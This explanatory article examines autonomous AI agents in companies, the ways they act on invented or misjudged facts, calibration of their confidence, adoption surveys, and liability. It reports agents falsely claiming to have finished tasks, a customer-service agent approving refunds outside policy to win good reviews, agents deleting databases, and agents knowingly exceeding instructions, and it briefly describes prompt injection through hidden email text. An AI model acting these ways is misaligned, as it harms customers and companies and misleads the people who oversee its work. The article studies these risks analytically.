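# Autonomous AI agents in companies and the risk of confident errors in unsupervised actions

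## What does it mean for an AI agent to hallucinate an action?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software and reads the result until it judges the task finished. Each request to outside software, such as a database query, a payment or a file deletion, is a tool call. Many companies let tool calls take effect before any employee has looked at them, which makes them unsupervised actions. A reader can ignore a fact that a chatbot invents, but an agent that acts on an invented fact changes a record or moves money. Researchers call this agent hallucination, but have not fully agreed on what the term covers.

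### The agent loop

In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) model an agent's work as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting step by step without a full view of the surroundings. Suppose, for example, that a retailer runs an agent for refunds, and a customer writes that she has sent back a kettle and would like her money.

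1. The agent receives a goal, g: refund this customer for the kettle.
2. It starts from a belief about the situation, b_t: who the customer is, what she bought, what the refund policy allows.
3. From the belief and the goal it produces a plan for the next step, p_t = Φ(b_t, g): look up the order.
4. It turns the plan into an action, a_t = E(b_t, p_t), usually a tool call: a query to the order database.
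5. The retailer's systems respond. A payment changes their true state from s_t to s_(t+1), while a query leaves it alone. Either way the agent gets an observation, o_(t+1), such as an order record or an error message.
6. The agent stores the action and the observation in its memory and updates its belief to b_(t+1). The loop then returns to step 3.

"Belief" here means the information on which the agent's next step depends, and it implies nothing about awareness. In a typical agent, that information is mostly text. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucinated actions, lists three parts: the task instructions, the history of past actions and results, and the current observation, which might be a web page, a file or the output of a tool.

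An agent changes a system that it mostly cannot see. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), which tests agents on replicas of office software such as Slack and Google Calendar, describes this as a function, f: (r, S) → (S′, O). The software takes a request r and its present state S, and produces a new state S′ and some output O. The agent has r because it wrote the request, and O because the software returned it, but it has neither S nor S′. If a refund tool returns "success", the agent has evidence that some refund went through. It may need another tool call to check S′ and find out whether the money reached the right person.

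In a household example from Lin and colleagues, a command to switch off the lights works 90% of the time, and otherwise a network delay or system error leaves them on. An agent that assumes the lights are off because it sent the command, without checking them, will be wrong one time in ten.

### From wrong sentences to wrong actions

The term "hallucination" predates AI agents, and its meaning has changed. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. Later it came to mean fluent text that is factually false.

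The same answer can be a hallucination under one of these meanings but not another. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. The reply contradicts its source, so it fails the summarization standard, even though it is correct as general knowledge. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who uses the word should first specify a reference world (a document, a database, a web page) and a rule for which source takes precedence in a conflict. An output is then a hallucination if it implies at least one claim that is false in that reference world. The obvious reference for a company's agent is the company's own live records.

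The definition also covers actions because an action implies claims too. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a submit button anyway, which falsely implies that the button exists.

Lin and colleagues define agent hallucinations as "fictitious or erroneous operations" that stem from overconfident behavior in reasoning, execution, perception, memorization or communication. They add that these errors usually arise inside the agent's own processing. They also stress that a wrong belief at one step affects the plan at the next, so the visible failure may come long after the mistake. The company examples in this table are illustrations, not recorded cases.

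| Type | What goes wrong | Example in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent misreads the goal, breaks it down badly or builds a plausible plan on a flawed assumption | An agent with orders to cancel unused software licenses treats "no login this month" as "unused" and cancels those of staff on parental leave |
| Execution | The agent picks a nonexistent or unsuitable tool, or fills in wrong, missing or invented parameters, and treats the step as done | An agent pays a supplier using an invented account reference |
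| Perception | The agent's internal version of an input differs from the input | An agent reads 1,480 euros on a scanned invoice as 7,480 and approves the larger sum |
| Memorization | The agent retrieves outdated, invented or mixed-up information from its memory, or edits that memory wrongly | A sales agent offers a customer a discount that expired last quarter |
| Communication | Agents pass inaccurate or invented information to each other as if it were reliable | A stock agent checks one of two warehouses and reports "no stock", and a purchasing agent orders more |

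The survey's examples differ a lot in how easy they are to notice. One agent calls a travel tool that does not exist. Software normally rejects such a call, and the error message gives the agent a chance to correct itself. Another agent, told to cancel the next morning's meetings, cancels every meeting that day. Each deletion is a valid operation, so the software reports no error. This is a silent error, a wrong change that triggers no warning, so later work builds on it.

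Lin and colleagues define hallucination broadly. They include, for example, an agent that plans a picnic on a fixed budget but leaves out the step of adding up the costs. Liu and colleagues would probably not call that hallucination, since they distinguish incorrect beliefs about the environment from planning errors, in which the agent's beliefs are correct but its action is bad. Zhang and colleagues likewise count a wrong action as hallucinated only if it is based on fabricated or misperceived information. A working definition based on what these accounts share is an action or statement that relies on something the agent invented or misjudged and treated as fact.

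### A refund to the wrong customer

Suppose the customer in the kettle example forgot to give her order number, which the refund tool requires. The agent could ask her for it or search the database by her name. Instead, it enters an invented number in the right format, which happens to belong to someone else's order. The tool accepts the number, pays out 64 euros and returns a confirmation with the account holder's name, which doesn't match the customer's. The agent then tells her that her refund is on its way and reports the case closed.

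Three separate things have gone wrong here.

- The false belief is that this order number is hers. Nothing in her message or in the database supports it.
- The action is the refund. It took effect before any person had reviewed it, and it broke no rule of the payment system.
- The false report is the statement that she has been refunded and the case is closed. A false report is an agent's statement about its own work that the record of its actions contradicts, and in this case the contradiction sits in the confirmation that the agent received.

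A wrong guess, a wrong action and a false report can each occur without the others. An agent can start from a wrong guess but ask before paying. It can pay the wrong person and then accurately report that the confirmation shows another name. It can also claim to have finished work that it never attempted.

The example is invented, but Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case from a simulated company. An agent had to send two employees, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, direct messages about their passwords. It wrote to Mike, then tried to open the chat with Mark, but the click was malformed and the screen stayed on Mike's chat. The agent acted as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. The page showed whose chat was open, so partial visibility doesn't explain the error.

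### Three meanings of "confident"

People describe errors like these as confident, and the word can mean at least three things.

An agent can sound assured when it reports an action it never took. It can say "Your refund is on its way" in the same tone whether or not it has issued the refund. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which proposes profiling AI systems the way psychologists profile people, warns that fluent language can obscure uncertainty, so that a guess reads as a fact.

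Confidence can mean the high probability a model states when someone asks how sure it is, such as "95%". Many deployed agents never produce such a number because nobody asks for one.

Confidence can also mean acting without asking. The refund agent expressed no certainty about the order number; it just entered the number and sent the request. Lin and colleagues seem to use this third sense when they call an agent's choice of tool overconfident, since their definition requires neither a confident tone nor a numerical estimate of confidence. This is also the sense that matters for harm in an unsupervised action, because the payment system processes a refund the same way whether or not the agent expressed doubt.

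### Calibration and discrimination

Only a stated probability can be scored directly, and it can be good in two different ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define both for agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success, so 80% of the tasks that an agent gives 80% confidence should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

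To score calibration, tasks are sorted into bins by stated confidence, and the gap between average confidence and actual success rate is measured in each bin. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of tasks. The discrimination score is the share of all possible pairs of one successful and one failed task in which the successful task had the higher confidence.

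Take two refund agents that each handle 100 cases, get 80 right and get 20 wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 80 correct refunds | 80% | 95% |
| Confidence on the 20 wrong refunds | 80% | 75% |
| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination score | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Agent A states 80% every time and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But all 1,600 pairs are ties, which the usual form of the measure scores as 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Agent B ranks every correct refund above every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated. It gave 20 cases a 75% chance of success, so 15 of them should have succeeded, but none did. Its average gap is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.19.

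B is far more useful to a company that wants to catch bad refunds. If the company held every case B rated below 90% for a person to check, it would stop all 20 wrong refunds without delaying any correct ones. A gives every case the same figure, so any threshold would let all 100 through or hold all 100. B's figures would still mislead anyone who read them as odds, for instance to estimate next month's losses. The company can fix this by comparing past figures with past outcomes and relabeling the figures to match. Relabeling would not help with A, because every case would still have the same figure.

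Both measures usually give one number for a whole task, which is coarse for an agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that measurement should cover the whole course of a task, not just its final result. A 95% figure for "refund handled" could average four safe steps with one that used an invented order number.

Good probabilities also don't guarantee good decisions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining scored 0. If a model's confidence is c, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, so it beats declining only when c is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is about 91% when λ is 10 and 99% when λ is 100.

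The models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 51% under penalties of 10 or more, and its choices agreed with the threshold rule in only 19% of cases. When the researchers applied the rule to its stated confidence, its normalized score rose from −0.69 to almost zero. The stated confidence was therefore useful for deciding when to answer, but the model did not use it that way. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier on exam questions rather than tool calls, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

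In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". The models withheld answers in 6% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across four models without step-by-step reasoning, confidence ratings in words had a discrimination of only 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness.

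The two results may be compatible, even though they appear to conflict. A model could state higher confidence in the answers it is more ready to commit to, yet not raise its threshold for committing when errors have worse consequences. Neither paper tests this explanation directly. If it holds, a refund agent's statement that it is "95% sure" is a better guide to whether it will issue the refund than to whether it should.

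Some researchers treat hallucination as mainly a calibration problem, in which models guess when they should say they don't know. Liu and colleagues respond that calibration removes the false claim but doesn't supply the missing fact. A well-calibrated refund agent would stop and ask for the order number. This would keep it from sending 64 euros to a stranger, but the case would stay open until someone provided the number.

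### What the term leaves out

The same wrong refund can have causes other than hallucination. An attacker might hide text in an email that instructs any agent reading it to refund a particular order. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the error comes from outside the agent. Zhang and colleagues treat such manipulation separately from the ordinary working conditions they test, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their measurements. Low hallucination rates in tests like these are therefore not evidence that an agent can resist attacks.

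The term also excludes agents that knowingly exceed their instructions, as in the 2026 incidents at AI laboratories. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) mention one of these incidents in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. The distinction is clear in principle but less so in practice. Zhang and colleagues count an action that exceeds the limits of its task as a hallucination because it is unfaithful to the instructions. Liu and colleagues would first ask whether the agent understood those limits correctly. If it did, they would classify the action as a failure to follow instructions.

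Liu and colleagues exclude from hallucination cases in which a model registers its own uncertainty but has been trained to give a confident-sounding answer anyway. Their formal definition, however, depends only on whether the output implies a false claim, so the invented order number counts either way. The formal test is more practical for a company, which sees a number in its agent's logs but can rarely tell whether the model's internal picture was wrong or the model was guessing to fill the field.

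The most open dispute is over whether a false report counts as a hallucination. Lin and colleagues classify both invented parameters and claims to have completed steps that never happened as execution hallucinations. Pysklo and colleagues describe one of their agents as hallucinating task completion when it claimed to have created a shared collection of files that it never created. Smyth and colleagues treat overclaiming as a separate category because it contradicts the agent's own tool records, whereas they judge hallucination against the input or general knowledge. The kettle case contains two hallucinations under the wider usage, the invented order number and the closing message, but under the narrower one the closing message is an overclaim. Two vendors could therefore publish different hallucination rates from identical logs while both following a published definition.

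## Why has the worry moved from occasional errors to confident ones?

When companies first put chatbots on their websites, a wrong answer had no effect until a customer or employee believed it and acted on it, and that person might notice the mistake first. An unsupervised agent's actions take effect without anyone reviewing them first.

### A person between the answer and its effect

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a well-known dispute over a chatbot's answer. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to an Air Canada page with the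 opposite rule, that the airline accepts no such claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and applied for the difference within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission." He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all of it. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one page of a company's site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

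Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the case may not involve a language model at all. It still shows how people used to have to act on a wrong answer before it had any effect. The chatbot's answer cost nothing until Moffatt bought the tickets, and Moffatt could have followed the link first. Air Canada's staff then read the claim and rejected it. If an agent with authority to pay refunds had worked from the same mistaken rule, it would have paid Moffatt and every other bereaved passenger who asked, and no complaint would have alerted the airline to the mistake.

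### How many companies use agents

McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), asked about AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said theirs was scaling such agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. The shares for individual functions were much lower, with 12% of respondents reporting that they were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

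A second survey, HFS Research's *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (2026), suggests that agents are less widespread. The study, conducted jointly with the IT services company Infosys, covered more than 500 decision-makers at the world's 2,000 largest companies. Only 16% reported enterprise-wide deployment, and 60% said their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks. Just 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys gave a different figure in the headline of its own announcement, reporting that 14% of enterprises have scaled agentic AI.

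These results can both be true, because a large company counts toward McKinsey's 40% if one department is scaling agents, while HFS Research's 16% covers only deployment across the whole enterprise. Both surveys also rely on managers' descriptions of what their companies do, and McKinsey and Infosys both sell help with deploying AI.

Other evidence suggests that most companies were still cautious at the end of 2025. *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025), published in Fortune, reports that Dev Rishi, a manager at the security company Rubrik, met executives from 180 companies over four months. Rishi found that about half were still experimenting, 25% were moving prototypes into production and 13% were scaling. None had reached what he called autonomous AI. So the worry is partly about where companies are heading, and the present risk lies with the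 minority that have gone furthest.

### How much freedom agents get

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from the company's own products to examine whether anybody looks at an agent's action before it takes effect, which adoption figures don't show. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public interface that other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's model, Claude. They separately studied sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where they could follow work from start to finish. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify each tool call by risk, autonomy and human involvement.

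| Measure | Result | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user lets all actions run without approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | The product asks for approval of each action by default, so new users start from a low level |
| Length of the longest stretches of unattended work (99.9th percentile) | From under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 | The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January |
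| Tool calls from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% | Claude could infer this only from the context of the call |
| Tool calls with a human involved in some way | 73% | An upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw involvement where there was none |
| Tool calls with an irreversible effect, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% | The sample mixes real work with tests and simulations |

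The 73% includes calls where a person was involved in any way, such as by steering the conversation, not only those a person approved in advance. If 73% is an upper bound, at least 27% of the calls showed no human involvement, though some of these may have been reviewed later in ways Anthropic could not observe. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones.

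The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible come to about 8,000 in the sample, though Anthropic presents the figure as reassuring. At the same rate, a company whose agents make 100,000 calls a day would take 800 irreversible actions daily. Mistakes in the other 99.2% can be reversed only if someone finds them. For example, a wrong credit limit that takes seconds to correct may stay wrong for a year because no one notices it.

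Some of the findings count against the worry. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had not stopped paying attention. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping.) The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

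It is less clear whether this holds outside programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. The data also end in early 2026, and use has grown since. In a later study of coding sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

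### Who changed the framing, and when

Consultants and software vendors made the argument early. In August 2025, Infosys published a survey of more than 1,500 executives on responsible AI "in the agentic era", with the headline claim that 95% of enterprises had faced AI incidents (Infosys, 2025). BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on managing AI, stated the new concern more directly in December 2025 in the article *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?* It described an expense-report agent that could not interpret the receipts and made up plausible entries, including names of restaurants that did not exist. BCG also cited a survey with MIT Sloan Management Review in which 10% of companies let agents make decisions, a share it expected to reach 35% within three years.

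BCG's other evidence, a 21% rise in reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2025 in a public database, is weaker. The count covers every kind of AI and can rise because more people use AI or report problems, so it cannot show that any given action has become more likely to go wrong.

People at companies that deploy agents shared some of this concern. At the event where Rishi spoke, Kathleen Peters of the credit bureau Experian predicted that agents would "go rogue in unexpected ways." Chandhu Nair of the retailer Lowe's said that responsibility is hard to trace when something goes wrong.

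In a CNBC article published on March 1, 2026, Noe Ramos, who runs AI operations at the software company Agiloft, gave the worry its slogan. "Autonomous systems don't always fail loudly. It's often silent failure at scale," she said, as Market Realist quoted her. She added that small errors can accumulate over weeks or months because nothing crashes. The vendor Beam AI soon borrowed the phrase for the title of a blog post, *Silent Failure at Scale*.

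The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV reported two cases from the CNBC article. In one, a drinks manufacturer's AI system did not recognize new holiday labels, treated the cans as a sign of an error, and kept ordering production runs until the company had hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. In the other, which IBM discovered, a customer service agent began approving refunds outside company policy after such approvals had brought it good reviews.

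Only the drinks case clearly fits the definition of agent hallucination, since the system misread its input and acted on the error. The refund agent seems to have pursued the wrong goal, and nothing in the account suggests that it had any fact wrong. Both stories come from people who work for technology suppliers, and neither names the company involved. Ramos's remedy was to have people watch for anomalies instead of approving each output, a change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

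By May 2026 the general press had picked up a related complaint. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that AI tools may hallucinate less but still give inaccurate answers in polished, assured language. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and chief technology officer of the AI company Scaled Cognition, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines." Here "confident" describes the tone of a text, and the danger is that readers stop checking, whereas BCG's title describes an agent that doesn't ask. Most of the Axios article concerns medical notes, quotations and other text that a person is supposed to review, though it notes that nobody is quite sure where humans fit once agents act by themselves.

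The two dangers can reinforce each other. As answers get better, people have less reason to check them, and a company that rarely finds mistakes in an agent's work will be tempted to let the agent send its drafts unchecked.

In September, Das and Aryan (2026) wrote in *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* that companies worry less about agents with their own agenda than about unintended decisions by unpredictable systems with access to critical operations. They quoted Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and one of the few people in this history who doesn't speak for a company. He considers it a "really bad idea" to let software autonomously carry out a language model's plans, because the output is unpredictable. By November the concern had also appeared in legal advice. Mayer Brown, a law firm whose clients buy and sell such systems,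 described a shift from "bad text output" to "destructive real-world actions" in *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026).

Coding agents deleted company databases in 2025 and 2026, which made the concern easier to believe. Most of the people who spread it sell consulting, software or legal advice, and would gain if companies took it seriously. They may still be right, and the central claim can be checked with some arithmetic.

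### Fewer errors per action, more errors that nobody catches

Suppose a company replaces a chatbot with an agent that is five times less likely to make a mistake. The numbers here are invented. "Caught" means a person or an automatic check detects the error before it does harm.

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers or actions per day | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 5% | 1% |
| Wrong answers or actions | 50 | 200 |
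| Share of errors caught | 90% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 45 | 40 |
| **Uncaught errors per day** | **5** | **160** |

The number of uncaught errors is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of actions, e is the error rate and c is the share of errors caught. The number of actions rose by a factor of 20, the error rate fell by a factor of 5, and the share of errors that go uncaught rose from 10% to 80%, a factor of 8. The number of uncaught errors therefore rose by a factor of 20 × 1/5 × 8 = 32.

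Volume is only part of the explanation. An uncaught error occurs in 0.8% of the agent's actions, compared with 0.5% of the chatbot's answers, so the company would be worse off even if the agent did no more work than the chatbot. To get back to 5 uncaught errors a day, the company would have to either reduce the agent's error rate to about 0.03% (one wrong action in 3,200) or catch 97.5% of the errors instead of 20%.

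One objection to this comparison is that an answer and an action are not equal units. An agent may need 20 tool calls for a job that a chatbot handles in one answer, and many of those calls only look something up. If one action in ten changes anything, and errors are spread evenly, the 160 uncaught errors include 16 wrong changes. That is still three times the chatbot's figure, and an error in a lookup can lead to a wrong change later.

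The 90% catch rate for the chatbot may also be too high. Moffatt did not catch the airline's mistake, and Axios reports that convincing errors get past users. If readers caught only half, the chatbot would leave 25 uncaught errors a day. The agent's 20% could be too low for a company with good automatic checks, or too high for one with none. The ranking holds under a fairly wide range of assumptions. However, the factor of 32 has no empirical basis, because no survey or study cited so far measures the real catch rates.

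Averages also don't show whether such errors are spread out or clustered. If the agent misreads one policy, it can make the same mistake in every case the policy covers. The company might see no errors for a month and then several thousand in a day, as with the drinks cans.

In this model, confidence matters mainly because it affects c. If an agent stops to ask, a person can catch the error, but if it acts on a guess, nobody has a reason to check.

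### Is hallucination even the main problem?

The enterprise AI company ChatSee published figures in July 2026 that seem to contradict this. *ChatSee warns of AI failures beyond hallucinations* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 10,000 incidents from 2023 to 2026 and found that fewer than 10% were related to hallucination. Failures of execution and action had risen 62% from a baseline in the second quarter of 2024. Breakdowns in resolution and escalation, where a problem stays unsolved or never reaches the right person, made up 31.1%.

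ChatSee's chief executive, Sekhar Sarukkai, gave the example of a bank customer who reports suspicious activity. The customer gets a polite, compliant reply, but the case never goes to a human reviewer. He called this a serious failure "even if the model never hallucinated."

The results depend heavily on how ChatSee sorted the incidents into its more than 150 categories. One analyst could file the kettle refund under hallucination because the order number was invented. Another could call it an execution failure because the payment was wrong, and a third a resolution breakdown because the customer never got her money. Hallucination is a cause, while the other two labels describe the result. Under the broad definition by Lin and colleagues, many execution failures are also hallucinations.

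If a third of the resolution and escalation breakdowns began with something the system had invented or misjudged, counting them as hallucinations would add about 10 percentage points to the hallucination share, roughly doubling it. Tarre's account does not show the true proportion, which could be much lower or higher.

Relabeling doesn't explain the whole finding, though. The bank's system might have wrongly concluded that the report was harmless, which would be the kind of misjudgment discussed here. Or the bank might never have built a route from the chatbot to its fraud team. In that case, the failure involved no false conclusion, and better factual accuracy wouldn't have prevented it. ChatSee is right to warn that a company would miss failures like this if it tested its agents only for invented facts.

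The 62% is harder to use. Few companies had agents in early 2024, so the number of action failures would have grown even if agents had become much more reliable. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of actions. ChatSee combined public incident reports, community complaints, agent logs, datasets and its own research, and a change in that mix could change each category's share of the failures. Its data can also only include failures that somebody noticed, so the silent errors that Ramos believes are common are the most likely to be missing.

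ChatSee's figures narrow the worry about confident errors without refuting it. They don't support the idea that invented facts cause most failures of enterprise AI. They fit better with the view that harm increasingly comes through actions, with mistaken beliefs as one of several causes. Finding out how much of the harm mistaken beliefs cause would require recording, for each incident, what the agent had wrong, if anything, and what it then did.

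### Who pays for the mistake?

The decision against Air Canada rested on negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. This test suits cases where an agent gives a wrong answer, but it fits less well when an agent cancels the order of someone who never read or relied on anything it wrote. That person would need a different claim, perhaps for breach of contract or ordinary negligence, and the Moffatt decision offers little guidance on either.

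The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has modest authority. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's comment on the case, treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar disputes to follow. Business Law Today noted that it isn't a court decision, but described it as a reminder that companies are liable for what their AI tools do.

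Contract terms might protect a company against claims from its own customers. Air Canada tried this defense but never gave the tribunal the relevant part of its contract, so Rivers did not have to decide whether the terms would have helped.

A company that has paid for its agent's mistake may then try to recover the money from the agent's supplier. In an example from the law firm Mayer Brown, a company wants 10 chairs at $100 each, but its agent enters a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, spending $100,000 instead of $1,000. If the contract caps the supplier's damages below that loss, the company might argue that the error was gross negligence, which could let it recover more than the cap. If an agent injures an outsider, Mayer Brown expects the company and the supplier to dispute which of them should have built the missing guardrail, how much the company had modified the agent, and what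 instructions the company gave it. The firm cites no decided cases for these predictions.

Hawthorne (2026) wrote in the legal news service Law360 that leaders of prominent AI companies now warn that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not prevent agents from taking unauthorized actions. An injured outsider could cite these warnings to argue that the harm was foreseeable. A supplier could reply that its customer had heard the same warnings and deployed the agent anyway.

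All of these claims depend on someone noticing the loss and being able to prove it. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. If an agent removes a customer's discount without telling her, she may not know she has a claim, and so bear the loss herself.

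## Why does an agent act on a guess?

The refund agent in the kettle example made up an order number when it could have asked the customer for hers. Agents make such guesses partly because of how developers train and test language models. Other causes are gaps in the instructions and records a company gives an agent, and the way agents pass on their conclusions.

### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

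Kalai and colleagues trace confident wrong answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can only memorize them, and it may have seen a given person's birthday once or never. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model fresh from pretraining will get such facts wrong at a rate close to or above the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Order numbers are similar. A model can't work out the right number from a customer's name, but any number in the right format looks plausible.

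A model could still answer "I don't know", and the second stage, post-training, ought to teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Guessing therefore scores higher on average if the model has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, for example, it averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by declining to answer.

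The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. The problem also affects tests of agents, since the nine include SWE-bench, which runs automatic checks on a coding model's changes to real software. A coding agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted would get no credit for asking. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance.

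This argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but it doesn't measure how many of a deployed model's fabrications they cause. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) makes the same case and notes that the problem persists in the best models despite years of partial remedies.

Their own remedy is to change the scoring and to print the new rule in the question. Each question states a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

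p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering raises the expected score when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling pt on both sides leaves p > t. To get the best expected score, a model should therefore answer exactly when its confidence exceeds the target. A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, a target of 75% needs 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and a target of 90% needs 9. A target of zero carries no penalty, as in ordinary grading. Wang and colleagues used the same threshold in their exam experiment, but they calculated the threshold from the penalty instead of the penalty from the threshold.

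Training one model to follow different confidence targets has been hard. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that most earlier training methods used a single fixed penalty, which teaches one level of caution for every situation, and that earlier attempts at adjustable caution produced models that couldn't tell the targets apart. The paper claims the first success with a single model, but it dates from October 2026, so others have had little time to check the claim.

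### When acting beats stopping

The same reasoning works for actions, with money in place of points. Suppose a correct action gains G, a wrong one loses L, and stopping gains and loses nothing. Acting beats stopping when pG − (1 − p)L is above zero, which rearranges to

p > L/(G + L).

The exam rule is the special case in which G is 1 and L is t/(1 − t).

Suppose an agent finds what looks like a duplicate customer account. Deleting it saves $5 of staff time if it is a duplicate, but costs the company $5,000 if it isn't. The agent should delete the account only if the probability that it's a duplicate is above 5,000/5,005, or about 99.9%. Even at 99%, the expected result is 0.99 × $5 − 0.01 × $5,000, a loss of about $45 per deletion.

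Models do have some confidence threshold of their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, by now an old model, could decline to answer questions and wasn't told how sure it had to be to answer. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to its answers, was 77%. That would be a sensible threshold if a mistake cost a little over three times what a success gained. In the deletion example, a mistake costs 1,000 times what a success gains, so an agent that acted at 77% confidence would lose about $1,146 on average each time.

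The agent needs to know L to use a better threshold, but it rarely does. The command that deletes an account is the same whether or not a backup exists. The damage from a wrong deletion depends on how soon someone notices, and may also depend on a contract the agent has never seen or on whether the customer logs in tomorrow or next year. The company may not know L either, and its instructions to the agent almost certainly don't include it.

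An agent can't easily learn from tests how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues considered penalties that reflect real harm but rejected them as impractical, because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Their scheme also treats all mistakes on a question as equally bad. That is tolerable in an exam, but a company's agent might both reschedule meetings and delete databases, and a mistaken deletion can do far more harm.

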